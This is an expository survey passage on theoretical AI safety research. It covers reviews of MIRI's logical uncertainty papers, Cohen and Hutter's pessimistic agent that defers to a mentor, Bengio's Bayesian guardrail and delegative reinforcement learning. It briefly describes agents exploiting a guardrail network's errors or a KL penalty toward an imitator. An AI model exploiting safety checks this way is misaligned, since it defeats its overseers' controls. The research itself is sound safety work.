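Both papers are about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that already follow from what one knows. For example, nobody has computed the 10^100th decimal digit of π, so it seems sensible to assign a 10% probability to its being a 7. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires anyone who is certain of some axioms to be certain of everything those axioms imply. Logicians call probabilities that obey such rules coherent. Under coherent probabilities, every theorem has probability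 1, including every true statement about what a program outputs, so no program can compute them.

A program can still approach a coherent assignment in stages, by giving each sentence a provisional probability and revising it later. Convergence alone is a weak requirement, since the program could give a sentence an absurd probability until it finds a proof, and only then switch to 1. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) added requirements for any list of sentences that a program can write out quickly (the nth sentence in time polynomial in n).

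Their definition has three conditions. The probability of a contradiction must go to 0. If a program quickly lists sentences that each provably imply the next, the probability of the nth sentence at stage n must converge. If a program quickly lists triples of sentences, and provably exactly one sentence in each triple is true, the sum of the nth triple's probabilities at stage n must approach 1. It follows that if a program quickly lists theorems, the probability of the nth theorem at stage n approaches 1, because each theorem forms such a triple with two contradictions. This holds even if the proofs grow too long for the program to have found them by then.

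The paper also gives an algorithm that meets the definition. At stage n, it draws 2^n random strings, runs each one as a program for 2^n steps, and reads the output as a list of sentences. It accepts each list unless a search through every proof of length up to 2^n finds a contradiction with what it has already accepted. A sentence's probability is the chance that this process accepts it. The number of possible proofs is exponential in 2^n, so the running time is doubly exponential in n. At stage 10, the longest proofs have 1,024 symbols, and even a two-symbol alphabet gives about 10^308 strings of that length.

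The definition does not solve the problem of the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues had no reason to expect their algorithm to settle on 10%, because frequencies and logical relationships are different kinds of patterns.

### Forecasts with ever-longer delays

*Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) studies frequencies. It treats the problem as prediction with expert advice, in which a learner uses a collection of forecasters to predict the results of larger and larger computations. The learner sees each result only when the computation finishes, so it waits longer and longer for feedback.

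One reviewer gave an example to show why no learner can guarantee low regret in this setting. Suppose the outcome of prediction n arrives after e^n steps. By step 1,000,000, the learner has made a million predictions but has seen only 13 outcomes, since e^14 is about 1.2 million. That is too little evidence to tell which forecaster to follow, so its regret can keep growing in proportion to time.

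The paper's example shows that even a perfect forecaster can have high regret. Someone flips a fair coin and uses the result once, flips a second coin and uses the result 10 times, flips a third and uses it 100 times, and so on. The forecaster has to make all its predictions about a coin before it learns how the coin landed. The best forecast is always 50%, which loses 0.25 per prediction under squared error. A "gambler" who always predicts heads with certainty loses 0 or 1 each time. If the seventh coin, which covers a million predictions, lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111,111 on the first six coins and nothing on the seventh. The 50% forecaster has lost 277,778 over all seven, so its regret is at least 166,667, or 0.15 per prediction. If the coin lands tails, a gambler who always predicts tails beats the forecaster by at least as much. The average regret never shrinks, because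 each coin covers more predictions than all the earlier ones together.

The algorithm, EvOp, compares two forecasters only on a subset of their predictions, chosen so that each prediction came after the result of the previous one. In the coin example, it can use at most one prediction per coin. The 50% forecaster loses 0.25 on each coin while the gambler loses 0.5 on average, so the 50% forecaster's total loss eventually becomes clearly lower. The main theorem shows that if one of the forecasters is Bayes-optimal, EvOp's predictions converge to that forecaster's. Bayes-optimal here means making the best possible predictions given the true probabilities and the results so far.

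Convergence can be extremely slow. With a hundred coins, it takes more than 10^99 predictions. The paper gives a finite-time bound for finitely many forecasters that keep disagreeing, but Garrabrant and colleagues wrote that "to call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." To calculate the bound, one starts from 1 and repeatedly applies a function that combines the delay in feedback with the time until the forecasters next disagree. The number of repetitions depends on the desired confidence. If feedback on prediction n takes e^n steps and the forecasters always disagree, four repetitions give a number with more than 1.6 million digits.

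### Objections to the computation required

All four outside reviewers objected to how much computation the algorithms require. One noted that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time, guessed that any other algorithm meeting the definition would be about as slow, and complained that the paper never discusses this. Another expected the search through proofs to become unmanageable before it produced any reasonable probabilities. A reviewer of the delays paper wrote that the authors cared only about whether their algorithm finishes, which made the results "somewhat insignificant".

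Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director and a co-author of both papers, answered many of the criticisms one by one in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016). He explained that MIRI had started from ideals such as Solomonoff's predictor, which is uncomputable and cannot handle mathematical conjectures, and was working toward something more realistic. It was not looking for practical algorithms. He wrote that "doubly exponential" in this context mainly means "computable", which is progress.

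This is a fair reply if Solomonoff's predictor is the right starting point, but the progress is in only one respect. The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* has no guarantee for its own problem comparable to the finite bound on the total error of Solomonoff's predictor.

One reviewer of the delays paper argued that people are uncertain about the results of computations only because they lack the computing power to run them. The reviewer therefore found it "rather intriguing if not self-defeating" to study this uncertainty with infinitely many experts and unlimited computing power.

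The same criticism applies to *Inductive Coherence*. Suppose the nth sentence on a list is about the 10^n-th digit of π. The sixth sentence is then about the millionth digit, which an ordinary computer can find within seconds. At stage 6, a doubly exponential algorithm takes something like 2^64 steps, or 18 billion billion, so calculating the digit would be much quicker than estimating its probability. The algorithm gets ahead of proofs only if one counts stages and ignores how long they take, and the paper makes clear that its guarantee concerns stages.

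Soares did not reply to this criticism directly. His answer about running time partly addresses it, since a definition could be useful even if the first algorithm to satisfy it is wasteful. But a definition that does not limit the time per stage leaves out much of what makes logical uncertainty a problem.

### Objections to guarantees in the limit

A reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* pointed out that someone who has to make a decision soon can run the algorithm for only a few stages, and would have no way to know whether the probability it gives is close to its final value. The reviewer strongly suspected that this question is undecidable, meaning that no program could answer it in general.

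A short argument confirms the suspicion. Suppose a program could tell whether a provisional probability is within 1/4 of its limit. One could then run the algorithm on any sentence until the program reported that the probability was this close, and answer "yes" if it was above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. The limit is 1 for every sentence that the axioms prove and 0 for every sentence that they refute, so the answer would be "yes" for the first group and "no" for the second. But logicians have long known that no program can separate the two groups for ordinary arithmetic. The argument applies to every computable method that converges to coherent probabilities, so a better algorithm would not help. In *Logical Induction*, the sequel to the two papers, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) acknowledged a similar limit on their own method, whose convergence rates are uncomputable.

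The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* was more concerned with asymptotics than with running time. The paper's definition allows a system to be certain of something it has not proved, if it would correct itself with more computation. Such a system could be dangerous if it had to act with limited computation, while a system that misses some patterns but represents its uncertainty accurately could be safe. The adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably now, and cited double Q-learning as an example of better research. Double Q-learning corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its options are.

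Soares agreed that such research is valuable, but thought other machine learning researchers were well placed to do it and MIRI would add more by working on problems that others would neglect. This explains MIRI's choice of topic, but doesn't address the adviser's doubt that a guarantee about the limit is informative about a system that has to stop and act.

A reviewer of the delays paper called its guarantee very weak, adding that "asymptotics is 'easy'". The reviewer also called its assumptions very strong. The learner needs access to a Bayes-optimal forecaster, and the loss must be strongly convex, which is true of squared error but not of many other losses. The reviewer asked why the paper did not simply use exponential weighting, the standard method for combining experts.

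Soares had a good answer to the last question. Exponential weighting fails in the coin example because after each coin it gives nearly all the weight to whichever gambler guessed correctly. Giving later predictions less weight would fix that example, but the problem returns if the kth coin covers 10^(10^k) predictions. He described the theorem as "less trivial than the reviewer recognized" but still not very large.

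Another reviewer doubted that the coin example is a problem for regret. The 50% forecaster has an expected loss of 0.25 per prediction and each gambler has an expected loss of 0.5, so the forecaster has no regret when expected losses are compared. The paper's definition gives a different result because it selects the best forecaster after the coins have landed and then takes the average, whereas the reviewer took the average first. Learning theorists use both definitions. The reviewer's version correctly ranks the 50% forecaster above the gamblers, but a learner sees only actual losses, so it would still need a method such as EvOp's to identify that forecaster. Soares did not make this argument, and wrote that he agreed with nearly all of that review.

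### Motivation, errors and difficulty

All six reviewers questioned the motivation, the assumptions or the relevance of the work. The reviewer who raised the undecidability problem first complained that nothing shows that the conditions in *Inductive Coherence* are the right ones, and asked, for example, why anyone should care about lists in which each sentence implies the next. The reviewer also asked what the probabilities mean for sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute, and how a user could add prior beliefs. The same reviewer compared the paper to Gold's work on learning in the limit, which Valiant's model had largely superseded, and wrote that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

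Soares replied that MIRI deliberately works on questions that fit poorly into established fields, hoping that some deep problems are neglected rather than hard. He accepted another reviewer's complaint that the paper lacks natural examples, and supplied one. Arithmetic, as usually formulated, has infinitely many axioms, and a simple adaptation of Solomonoff's predictor treats many of them as independent guesses. It therefore gives probability zero to the axioms all being true together, and cannot reason from them. The new algorithm can avoid this because a single short program can list all the axioms, and it accepts or rejects that list as a whole.

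The adviser who reviewed the delays paper objected mainly to its assumption of a Bayes-optimal forecaster. This assumption is a form of realizability, and it implies that whatever predicts short computations well will also predict long ones well. Much of the problem's difficulty is in whether that is true, so in the adviser's view the theorem hardly addresses the problem. The adviser did not cite the running time or the lack of useful rates as reasons for doubt.

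One outside reviewer found errors in the proof of the main theorem about delays. The proof used a quantity that reveals the eventual number of comparisons between forecasters, which is information about the future. It also used an inequality that holds for a fixed number of comparisons when the number was random. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his coauthor Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. The corrected paper adds up the probability of failure over every possible number of comparisons. The theorem survived, but the errors are unlikely to have helped the authors' standing with specialists.

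The same reviewer complained that the paper misdescribes earlier research. Pooria Joulani, András György and Csaba Szepesvári had already allowed unbounded delays in 2013, and had shown that regret grows more slowly than time if the delays do too. The corrected paper still describes their delays as bounded. But the other outside reviewer believed that nobody else had studied unbounded delays.

Learning theorists have continued to study such delays, with explicit bounds. In *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* (2020), for instance, a single learner facing unbounded delays adjusts its learning rate according to how much feedback is still missing. This helps when most feedback has arrived, but helps little when almost none has, as with delays of e^n. So the field accepted the topic, at least when theorists could calculate how much a delay worsened performance.

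In the most dismissive comment, a reviewer thought that any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results of the delays paper "in a day or two". The reviewer who found the errors estimated that an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. In an online discussion of MIRI's 2016 fundraiser, Soares conceded that both papers were "technically unimpressive" and said that the proof about delays had taken less than a week.

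His defense was that the two papers matter only together. *Inductive Coherence* respects logical relationships and the delays paper learns frequencies, but the obvious way of doing either one prevents the other. He argued that finding this out was the important step, and MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) had presented the papers this way when they came out. Reviewing each paper separately was a poor way to assess that claim, though the adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* noticed the conflict between the two approaches and thought it might be more interesting than the paper itself.

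Before the reviews came in, Soares had also given a 20% chance that outside reviewers would consider *Inductive Coherence* good, and an 8% chance for the delays paper. These predictions make his defense look less like an excuse, though anyone who thought the papers were weak would have predicted the same. He was too confident when he wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result about delays incorrect.

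### How much each objection counted

All six reviewers complained about relevance and assumptions. Four objected to the amount of computation required, and four objected to guarantees that hold only in the limit or come with useless bounds. The most detailed outside review of *Inductive Coherence* gives five reasons for doubting the model, including its running time and the unknown distance from the limit. An efficient algorithm with explicit convergence rates would have addressed those two reasons but not the other three.

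Efficiency played a larger part in the verdict on the delays paper than the number of objections about it suggests. The reviewer who thought a student could derive the results in a day or two said this was because the authors only had to show that their algorithm finishes, however long it takes. Requiring an efficient algorithm would have made the theorem harder to prove and so more impressive. Intractability and asymptotics may account for about half of the negative verdict on this paper. They probably account for less of the verdict on *Inductive Coherence*, where doubts about the definition seem to have mattered more.

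A third MIRI paper in the same exercise describes working software that helps a logical system reason about its own proofs. The outside reviewer was impressed, and estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately. Open Philanthropy's advisers nevertheless doubted that the work would matter much for AI safety. The review suggests that outside experts could admire MIRI's work when it was difficult and produced working software, although this was only one reviewer, from a different field.

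Open Philanthropy summed up the work it had reviewed as "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with the software paper as a notable exception. It compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. In August 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Its reasons for giving anything, which had little to do with the papers, included its uncertainty about its own assessment, MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

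### Logical induction and the later grants

The fifth result MIRI submitted was logical induction. MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so no outside reviewer saw it. Garrabrant and colleagues published it in September 2016, and it combines what the two earlier papers could achieve only separately.

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 30%. Every day, a program sets a price for each sentence, and traders can buy or sell at those prices. The program is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

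Suppose the program prices both a sentence and its negation at 45 cents. A trader can buy one share of each for 90 cents and is certain to receive $1, whichever is true. If a polynomial-time strategy could find such pairs on infinitely many days, its profits would grow without limit. The two prices must therefore approach a total of $1, which is the kind of logical consistency that *Inductive Coherence* required.

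The same criterion applies to the digits of π. Suppose that on day n the program charges 20 cents for the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7". If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share a day will pay out 10 cents per share on average and keep the other 10 cents as profit. To prevent this, the price must approach 10 cents, unless an efficient strategy can predict the digits better. Garrabrant and colleagues derived many other properties from the criterion, including that a logical inductor learns its own current probabilities without falling into the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

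MIRI's researchers also gave an algorithm that satisfies the criterion, and presented it as a counterpart to Solomonoff's predictor for uncertainty about logic instead of uncertainty about the world. The algorithm has the same two weaknesses as before. The researchers wrote that it uses its resources inefficiently, left its running time unspecified, and called the result "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Its guarantees hold in the limit or come with poor bounds on how long convergence takes. A logical inductor remains one if its prices are changed on any finite number of days, so a program could set absurd prices for a billion days and still qualify.

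The paper got more attention than its predecessors. Garrabrant and colleagues posted it on a report server for computational complexity researchers, and it came up on *Shtetl-Optimized*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's blog. Qiaochu Yuan introduced it to readers of a mathematics blog in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (2016). Yuan had interned at MIRI in 2013, so the post is weak evidence of independent interest.

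An expert's review had a much larger effect. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as before. It said it did so largely because a machine learning researcher whom the field regarded as outstanding had reviewed logical induction very positively. It had never found anyone of similar standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work.

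This review counts against the usual explanation. Logical induction is about as impractical as the work in the earlier papers, and its guarantees are just as asymptotic, yet a leading researcher was enthusiastic about it. The most obvious difference is that many desirable properties follow from one simple criterion, whereas reviewers had found the earlier definitions arbitrary. But the reviewer was one anonymous expert who was already interested in AI safety. Open Philanthropy wrote that, on balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical of the value of MIRI's research. It had also become less worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because it had since funded other groups in the field.

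The new grant settled a $1,000 bet. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, a critic named Gregory Lewis had said he thought the research was more likely to be weak than to have been misunderstood by the reviewers. Daniel Dewey, of Open Philanthropy's staff, had spent about 100 hours trying to understand it and remained unconvinced. Lewis bet that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favorable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI.

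In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million over two years. A committee set the amount by combining its members' judgments, and the published explanation contains no new assessment of the mathematics.

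## The pessimistic Bayesian agent published at COLT 2020

Four years after the MIRI reviews, the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT) accepted a paper with both supposed faults. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) described an agent that no computer could run on realistic problems, and their performance results hold only in the limit of infinite time. COLT's reviewers almost certainly noticed this, since Cohen and Hutter call the agent an "idealized Bayesian reinforcement learner" in the abstract and claim only that its value "approaches" a certain level.

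In a complex world, designers can't list every bad outcome and forbid them all. Cohen and Hutter wanted an agent that avoids even the disasters nobody has thought of. They faced a dilemma that work on AIXI had exposed. An agent must explore enough to find a good strategy, but exploring can lead it into traps. Their agent assumes the worst about anything new and leaves the exploring to a mentor.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

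The agent starts with a countable class of world-models, which are hypotheses about how the environment responds to its actions. The class can be as large as AIXI's. Each model has a positive prior probability, the true one is among them, and the agent updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every step. It then ranks the models and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. Finally, it follows the policy that does best in the worst of these models:

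π^β = arg max_π min_ν V(π, ν)

The minimum is over the models ν in the top set, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward as before, but discounted and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose a delivery robot has four world-models left and three routes to its customers. The table gives the value of each route in each model.

| World-model | Probability | Usual road | Bridge | Frozen lake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
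| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| B: traffic on the road | 25% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| C: the ice breaks | 12% | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D: the bridge collapses | 3% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 |

A Bayes-optimal agent averages each column and gets about 0.58 for the road, 0.68 for the bridge and 0.79 for the lake, so it crosses the lake despite a 12% chance of disaster. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent takes models A, B and C, which together have a probability of 97%. The worst cases in this set are 0.5 for the road, 0.7 for the bridge and 0 for the lake, so it crosses the bridge. It ignores the 3% chance that the bridge collapses, since that happens only in model D, which is outside the set. With β = 0.98, the set includes D, and the agent stays on the road.

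The threshold matters because unlimited pessimism severely impairs an agent. Cohen and Hutter cite 2003 experiments by Chris Gaskett in which planning for the worst possible case did more harm than good.

Even moderate pessimism could keep the robot on the road forever when a much better route exists, so the agent can ask a mentor to choose its next action. It keeps a second set of probabilities, over the policies the mentor might be following, and updates them whenever the mentor acts. At each step it samples one world-model and one mentor policy according to their probabilities, and calculates the value that policy would achieve in that world. It asks for help if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, which could be uniform between 0 and 2.

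With β = 0.95, the robot's own worst-case value is 0.7. If it draws model A and a mentor who would cross the lake, it compares 0.9 with 0.7. It then asks 10% of the time, because that is how often the margin is below the difference of 0.2. If it draws a mentor who would use the road, it doesn't ask. With β = 0.98, its own value is 0.5, and it asks 20% of the time after drawing model A and the mentor who would cross the lake. The agent also asks whenever every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

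### Why the top-ranked models merge with the truth

The performance results depend on a lemma that Cohen and Hutter call the merging of top opinions. Two models merge if the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any future event shrinks to zero. The lemma states that, with probability 1, every model in the top set eventually merges with the true one.

Earlier work by Hutter had shown that each model either merges with the truth or loses all its probability. For example, if a model gives each actual observation half the probability that the true model gives it, its weight relative to the true model halves every time, falling to about a millionth of its starting value after 20 observations. Cohen and Hutter then proved that the limits of all the models' probabilities sum to 1, so no probability keeps shifting forever to more and more obscure models. The top set therefore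 eventually contains only models from some finite group whose probabilities don't fall to zero. Each model in this group merges with the truth, and because the group is finite, the worst of them does too.

This only makes the agent good at predicting the results of its own behavior, as with AIXI. It learns to predict the results of the mentor's policy by letting the mentor act. Suppose the mentor's policy kept looking better than the agent's by some fixed amount. The probability of asking would then stay above some positive level at those times, so for any k, the agent would sometimes let the mentor act for k steps in a row. Its predictions about the first k steps of the mentor's policy would become accurate. Any advantage it still saw in that policy would have to come more than k steps ahead, and for large k discounting makes such an advantage negligible.

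Cohen and Hutter derive two asymptotic guarantees from this argument, both with probability 1. In the limit, the agent's policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Neither guarantee comes with a rate. For instance, the probability of asking at step t could fall as slowly as 1/ln t, which is still 7% after a million steps. The guarantee about value also compares the two policies from the agent's current situation, so, like asymptotic optimality, it does not penalize falling into a trap.

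Cohen and Hutter write that they would have preferred finite bounds but knew of none for the performance of agents in environments this general. They add that traps make regret bounds impossible in such environments, although later algorithms that ask for help achieve such bounds under stronger assumptions. Slow convergence may also be unavoidable for some of the agent's beliefs. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) point out that under a prior like AIXI's, confidence in a statement about the whole future, such as "no reward will ever be negative", can grow more slowly than any computable function.

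### Unprecedented events

The main safety theorem is not asymptotic. Let E be any event that a program can recognize within the limits on time and memory that define the class of world-models. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. Over its whole lifetime, either E never happens or the mentor takes the action that first brings it about. Here w(μ) is the prior probability of the true world μ, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. Nobody has to tell the agent what E is.

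The proof uses a twin of the true world that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The class is large enough to contain this twin, and c_E is the ratio of its prior probability to that of the true world. The two make the same predictions until E happens, so no evidence before then can change this ratio. The true world's probability is also unlikely ever to fall far, with at most a 1 in c chance that it drops to 1/c of its starting value. If β is close enough to 1, the twin therefore probably stays in the top set. Any policy that would cause E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another policy or asks the mentor.

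The twin is the same kind of hypothesis as the one in Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. It was a defect there, but Cohen and Hutter deliberately make their agent take such hypotheses seriously, for every simple enough event at once.

The guarantee requires the agent to consider very improbable hypotheses. Suppose the true world has a prior probability of 2^(−100) and the twin is 2^20 times less probable. To keep the chance of failure below 1%, the top set may leave out less than one part in 10^38 of the agent's total probability. Cohen and Hutter reply that the prior is "less of a bother than it appears", because the mentor could act alone until the true world had become fairly probable. If the true world reaches a probability of one half, the set may leave out far more, about five parts in a billion. But this training doesn't change c_E, so the agent would still have to plan around hypotheses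 that seem absurdly unlikely.

The agent would also avoid good surprises, since the theorem applies to every unprecedented event, harmful or not. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act and is less likely to outperform people. He was unsure how useful the agent would be at a safe level of pessimism. Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research for a newsletter, raised the same concern in a comment on the Alignment Forum version. He wrote that a safe agent might always defer to its mentor, though he still considered the idea valuable. The theorem that requests die out doesn't settle this because it doesn't limit how long that takes, so the missing rate is a practical objection here, and people interested in the result raised it.

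Another of the paper's results shows a gap in the protection. Suppose the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads gives a reward of 1 while tails gives 1/2. Cohen and Hutter prove that, whatever β is, the agent will pick heads more than half the time in the long run, which increases its reward. But an observer is then certain to become 99% sure at some point that the choices favor heads, an event that would rarely happen if the mentor made every choice.

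Combined with the safety theorem, this means that when β is very close to 1, the mentor almost always pushes the observer over the line. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to it, and an ordinary flip by the mentor takes the observer across. A designer therefore has to trust the mentor to avoid disaster in situations the agent has created, as well as those the mentor would have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern about their own agent.

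### The computation it would take

Cohen and Hutter say that their safety guarantee makes the agent intractable unless it uses a very simple class of models. Their appendix gives an algorithm for an approximate version, which computes the probabilities of enough models to identify the top set, then plans by listing every possible future up to the point where discounting makes the rest negligible. If the agent values each step's reward at 99% of the previous step's and tolerates an error of 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead. With two actions, two observations and three levels of reward, there are about 10^495 such futures, and the algorithm evaluates them under every model in the set.

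If the class contains only environments that a program can simulate quickly, the pessimistic agent is computable, unlike AIXI, but Ebtekar and Cohen call it "still very slow".

Cohen and Hutter hoped that better approximations to Bayesian reasoning would make their agent more practical, writing that the "rising tide will lift this boat". This is plausible for the performance results, which depend on the most probable models, but less so for safety. Approximations save computation mainly by neglecting improbable hypotheses, and the safety proof depends on keeping some very improbable ones.

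Cohen and Hutter's paper nevertheless appeared in the COLT proceedings, like Hutter's earlier work on AIXI. This is further evidence that the field's reviewers tolerate such theorems, but weaker evidence about whether other theorists wanted to build on the result. Cohen himself wrote the closest follow-up work, with a changing group of coauthors.

### Later versions with explicit bounds

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applied the idea to an agent that copies a human demonstrator and needs no rewards. The agent considers the most probable models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. It uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If one model gives left 70% and right 30%, while another gives each 50%, the agent has a 50% probability of going left, 30% of going right and 20% of asking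 for help.

This time there is an explicit bound. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · α^(−3) · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of actions, w is the prior probability of the true demonstrator, and α controls how many models the agent considers. A smaller α means more models. For a 99% chance that the true demonstrator always stays in the set, α must be at most a hundredth of w.

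The authors tested the agent on a toy problem in which it recommends restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator, and α was 10^(−14). Over 32,768 steps the agent asked for help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. If all the models start out equally probable, the theorem bounds the sum at about 2 × 10^50, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. The bound is finite where the 2020 results were asymptotic, but it doesn't usefully predict what the agent did. The authors called the dependence on α and w disappointing, said they did not know whether a better rate was possible, and invited further research. The paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, a leading journal, in 2022.

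Ebtekar and Cohen later returned to reward-seeking agents and replaced the search for the worst model with a simpler method. Their agent believes that rewards could be as low as −L, for some large L, while the real ones lie between 0 and 1. Once it has learned to expect good rewards, it believes it has little to gain from novelty and much to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer.

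Cohen and Hutter prove that, over the first T steps, the number of steps on which the agent's prospects are noticeably worse than its best mentor's grows no faster than about T^(2/3). They call this number regret, but they too compare policies from the agent's current position, so it omits damage already done. The agent is never the first to cause an event E if L is at least 2^(K(E)+C), where K(E) is the length of the shortest program that recognizes E and C is an unknown constant.

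Strengthening one of these two results weakens the other. If K(E) + C is only 20, L must be about a million. One term in the performance bound, 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), is then larger than T until T exceeds 10^38, so the bound is uninformative before that point. The agent is also uncomputable. Six years after the COLT paper, its successor has a rate of convergence but is no closer to being usable, so it isn't evidence of whether learning theorists would welcome a practical version.

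Some of the related work is closer to practice. In his Oxford doctoral thesis, Cohen (2023) developed a faster version of the Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating how uncertain a prediction is, and argued that pessimism based on such estimates is a viable route to safe agents. Reinforcement learning on language models commonly includes a penalty for straying from a trusted base model. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) showed that this penalty can fail when the base model is a Bayesian imitator, because the learner can exploit odd behavior that the imitator hasn't ruled out. Using the pessimistic imitator as the base avoids the problem, but the paper describes that imitator as intractable too.

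### Bayesian bounds on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of top set to build a guardrail, which is a check that blocks an AI system's risky actions. The paper was published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, is a pioneer of deep learning, so the idea reached at least one prominent researcher outside the small group that works on AIXI.

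The guardrail keeps a theory of the world if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones. It blocks an action if any theory it keeps gives too high a probability of harm. With the delivery robot's four models and α = 0.1, it keeps A, B and C, so it blocks the lake and allows the bridge. With α = 0.02, it also keeps D, so it blocks both.

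Bengio and colleagues assume that there are countably many theories and that the true one has a positive prior probability. If α is less than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate in the set, from the first step onward and even if the data change over time. When the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, a simpler rule is enough, which uses only the theory with the highest product of its own probability and its estimate of harm. That guarantee is asymptotic, because it holds only after some unknown number of observations.

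The experiment used a game with ten actions in which a reward above a certain level causes an explosion and ends the game. The agent considered 1,024 equally probable theories about how the rewards work. Bengio explains in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that the Bayesian calculations can be exact in a setting this small. For 95% confidence, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005, but with α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely died and earned little. The guaranteed version was therefore too cautious to be of much use, even with exact calculations. With α close to 1, the agent died often. At values in between, the guardrail did sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse than one that simply averages the probability of harm over all theories.

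Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution among their open problems, and suggest a mentor like Cohen and Hutter's as a possible remedy. To make the check tractable, they propose training a neural network to estimate the Bayesian probabilities, which would be fast once trained. They warn that finding the top set is much harder than estimating those probabilities, and that an agent might learn to exploit the network's errors.

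*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) addresses imperfect predictors. Its theorems bound the probability that training produces a predictor whose use, with a guardrail, raises the odds of harm by more than a chosen amount. The guardrail withholds any prediction that it estimates would raise those odds beyond a set limit compared with saying nothing, and people set this limit conservatively to allow for errors in the estimate. The guarantee therefore applies to the outcome of a training process that a developer could run, rather than to an agent with perfect Bayesian beliefs.

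## Asking a mentor for help, from Bayesian posteriors to regret bounds

Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantees for an agent with a mentor give no rate and ignore the damage the agent does while learning. Other researchers have studied nearly the same problem and proved regret bounds that count this damage. This line of work began with a Bayesian agent and a guarantee in the limit. By 2026, it had led to a paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* with an explicit rate and no prior over possible worlds, so it is a good test of whether learning theorists respond when an alignment problem gets a finite-time bound.

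### Delegative reinforcement learning

Vanessa Kosoy's online post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* starts from an idealized agent that has a countable set of hypotheses, one of which is true, and can let a mentor act in its place. Kosoy proved that the agent earns most of the available reward in the limit as it plans further ahead. The proof assumes a quite good mentor, whose most likely choice is always the best action. In 2017 Kosoy weakened this condition in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, which gives a rate for finitely many hypotheses but still only a limit for infinitely many.

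*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the formal version. The environment is a Markov decision process, so the next state depends only on the current state and the action. At each step the agent sees the state and either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor (Kosoy's term is "advisor") chooses the action, and the agent sees the choice and the result.

In every state, the mentor must never take an action that lowers the reward achievable in the long run, so it never enters a trap. It must also have a probability of more than ε of taking an action that is optimal in the long run. A mentor who acts at random can meet both conditions if every action is harmless, so the agent can't succeed just by delegating forever.

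The agent starts with N equally probable hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behavior. Like the agent Leike studied, it uses Thompson sampling, drawing a hypothesis from time to time and following the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks its other hypotheses. If any implies that the mentor would never take this action here, the agent delegates to the mentor.

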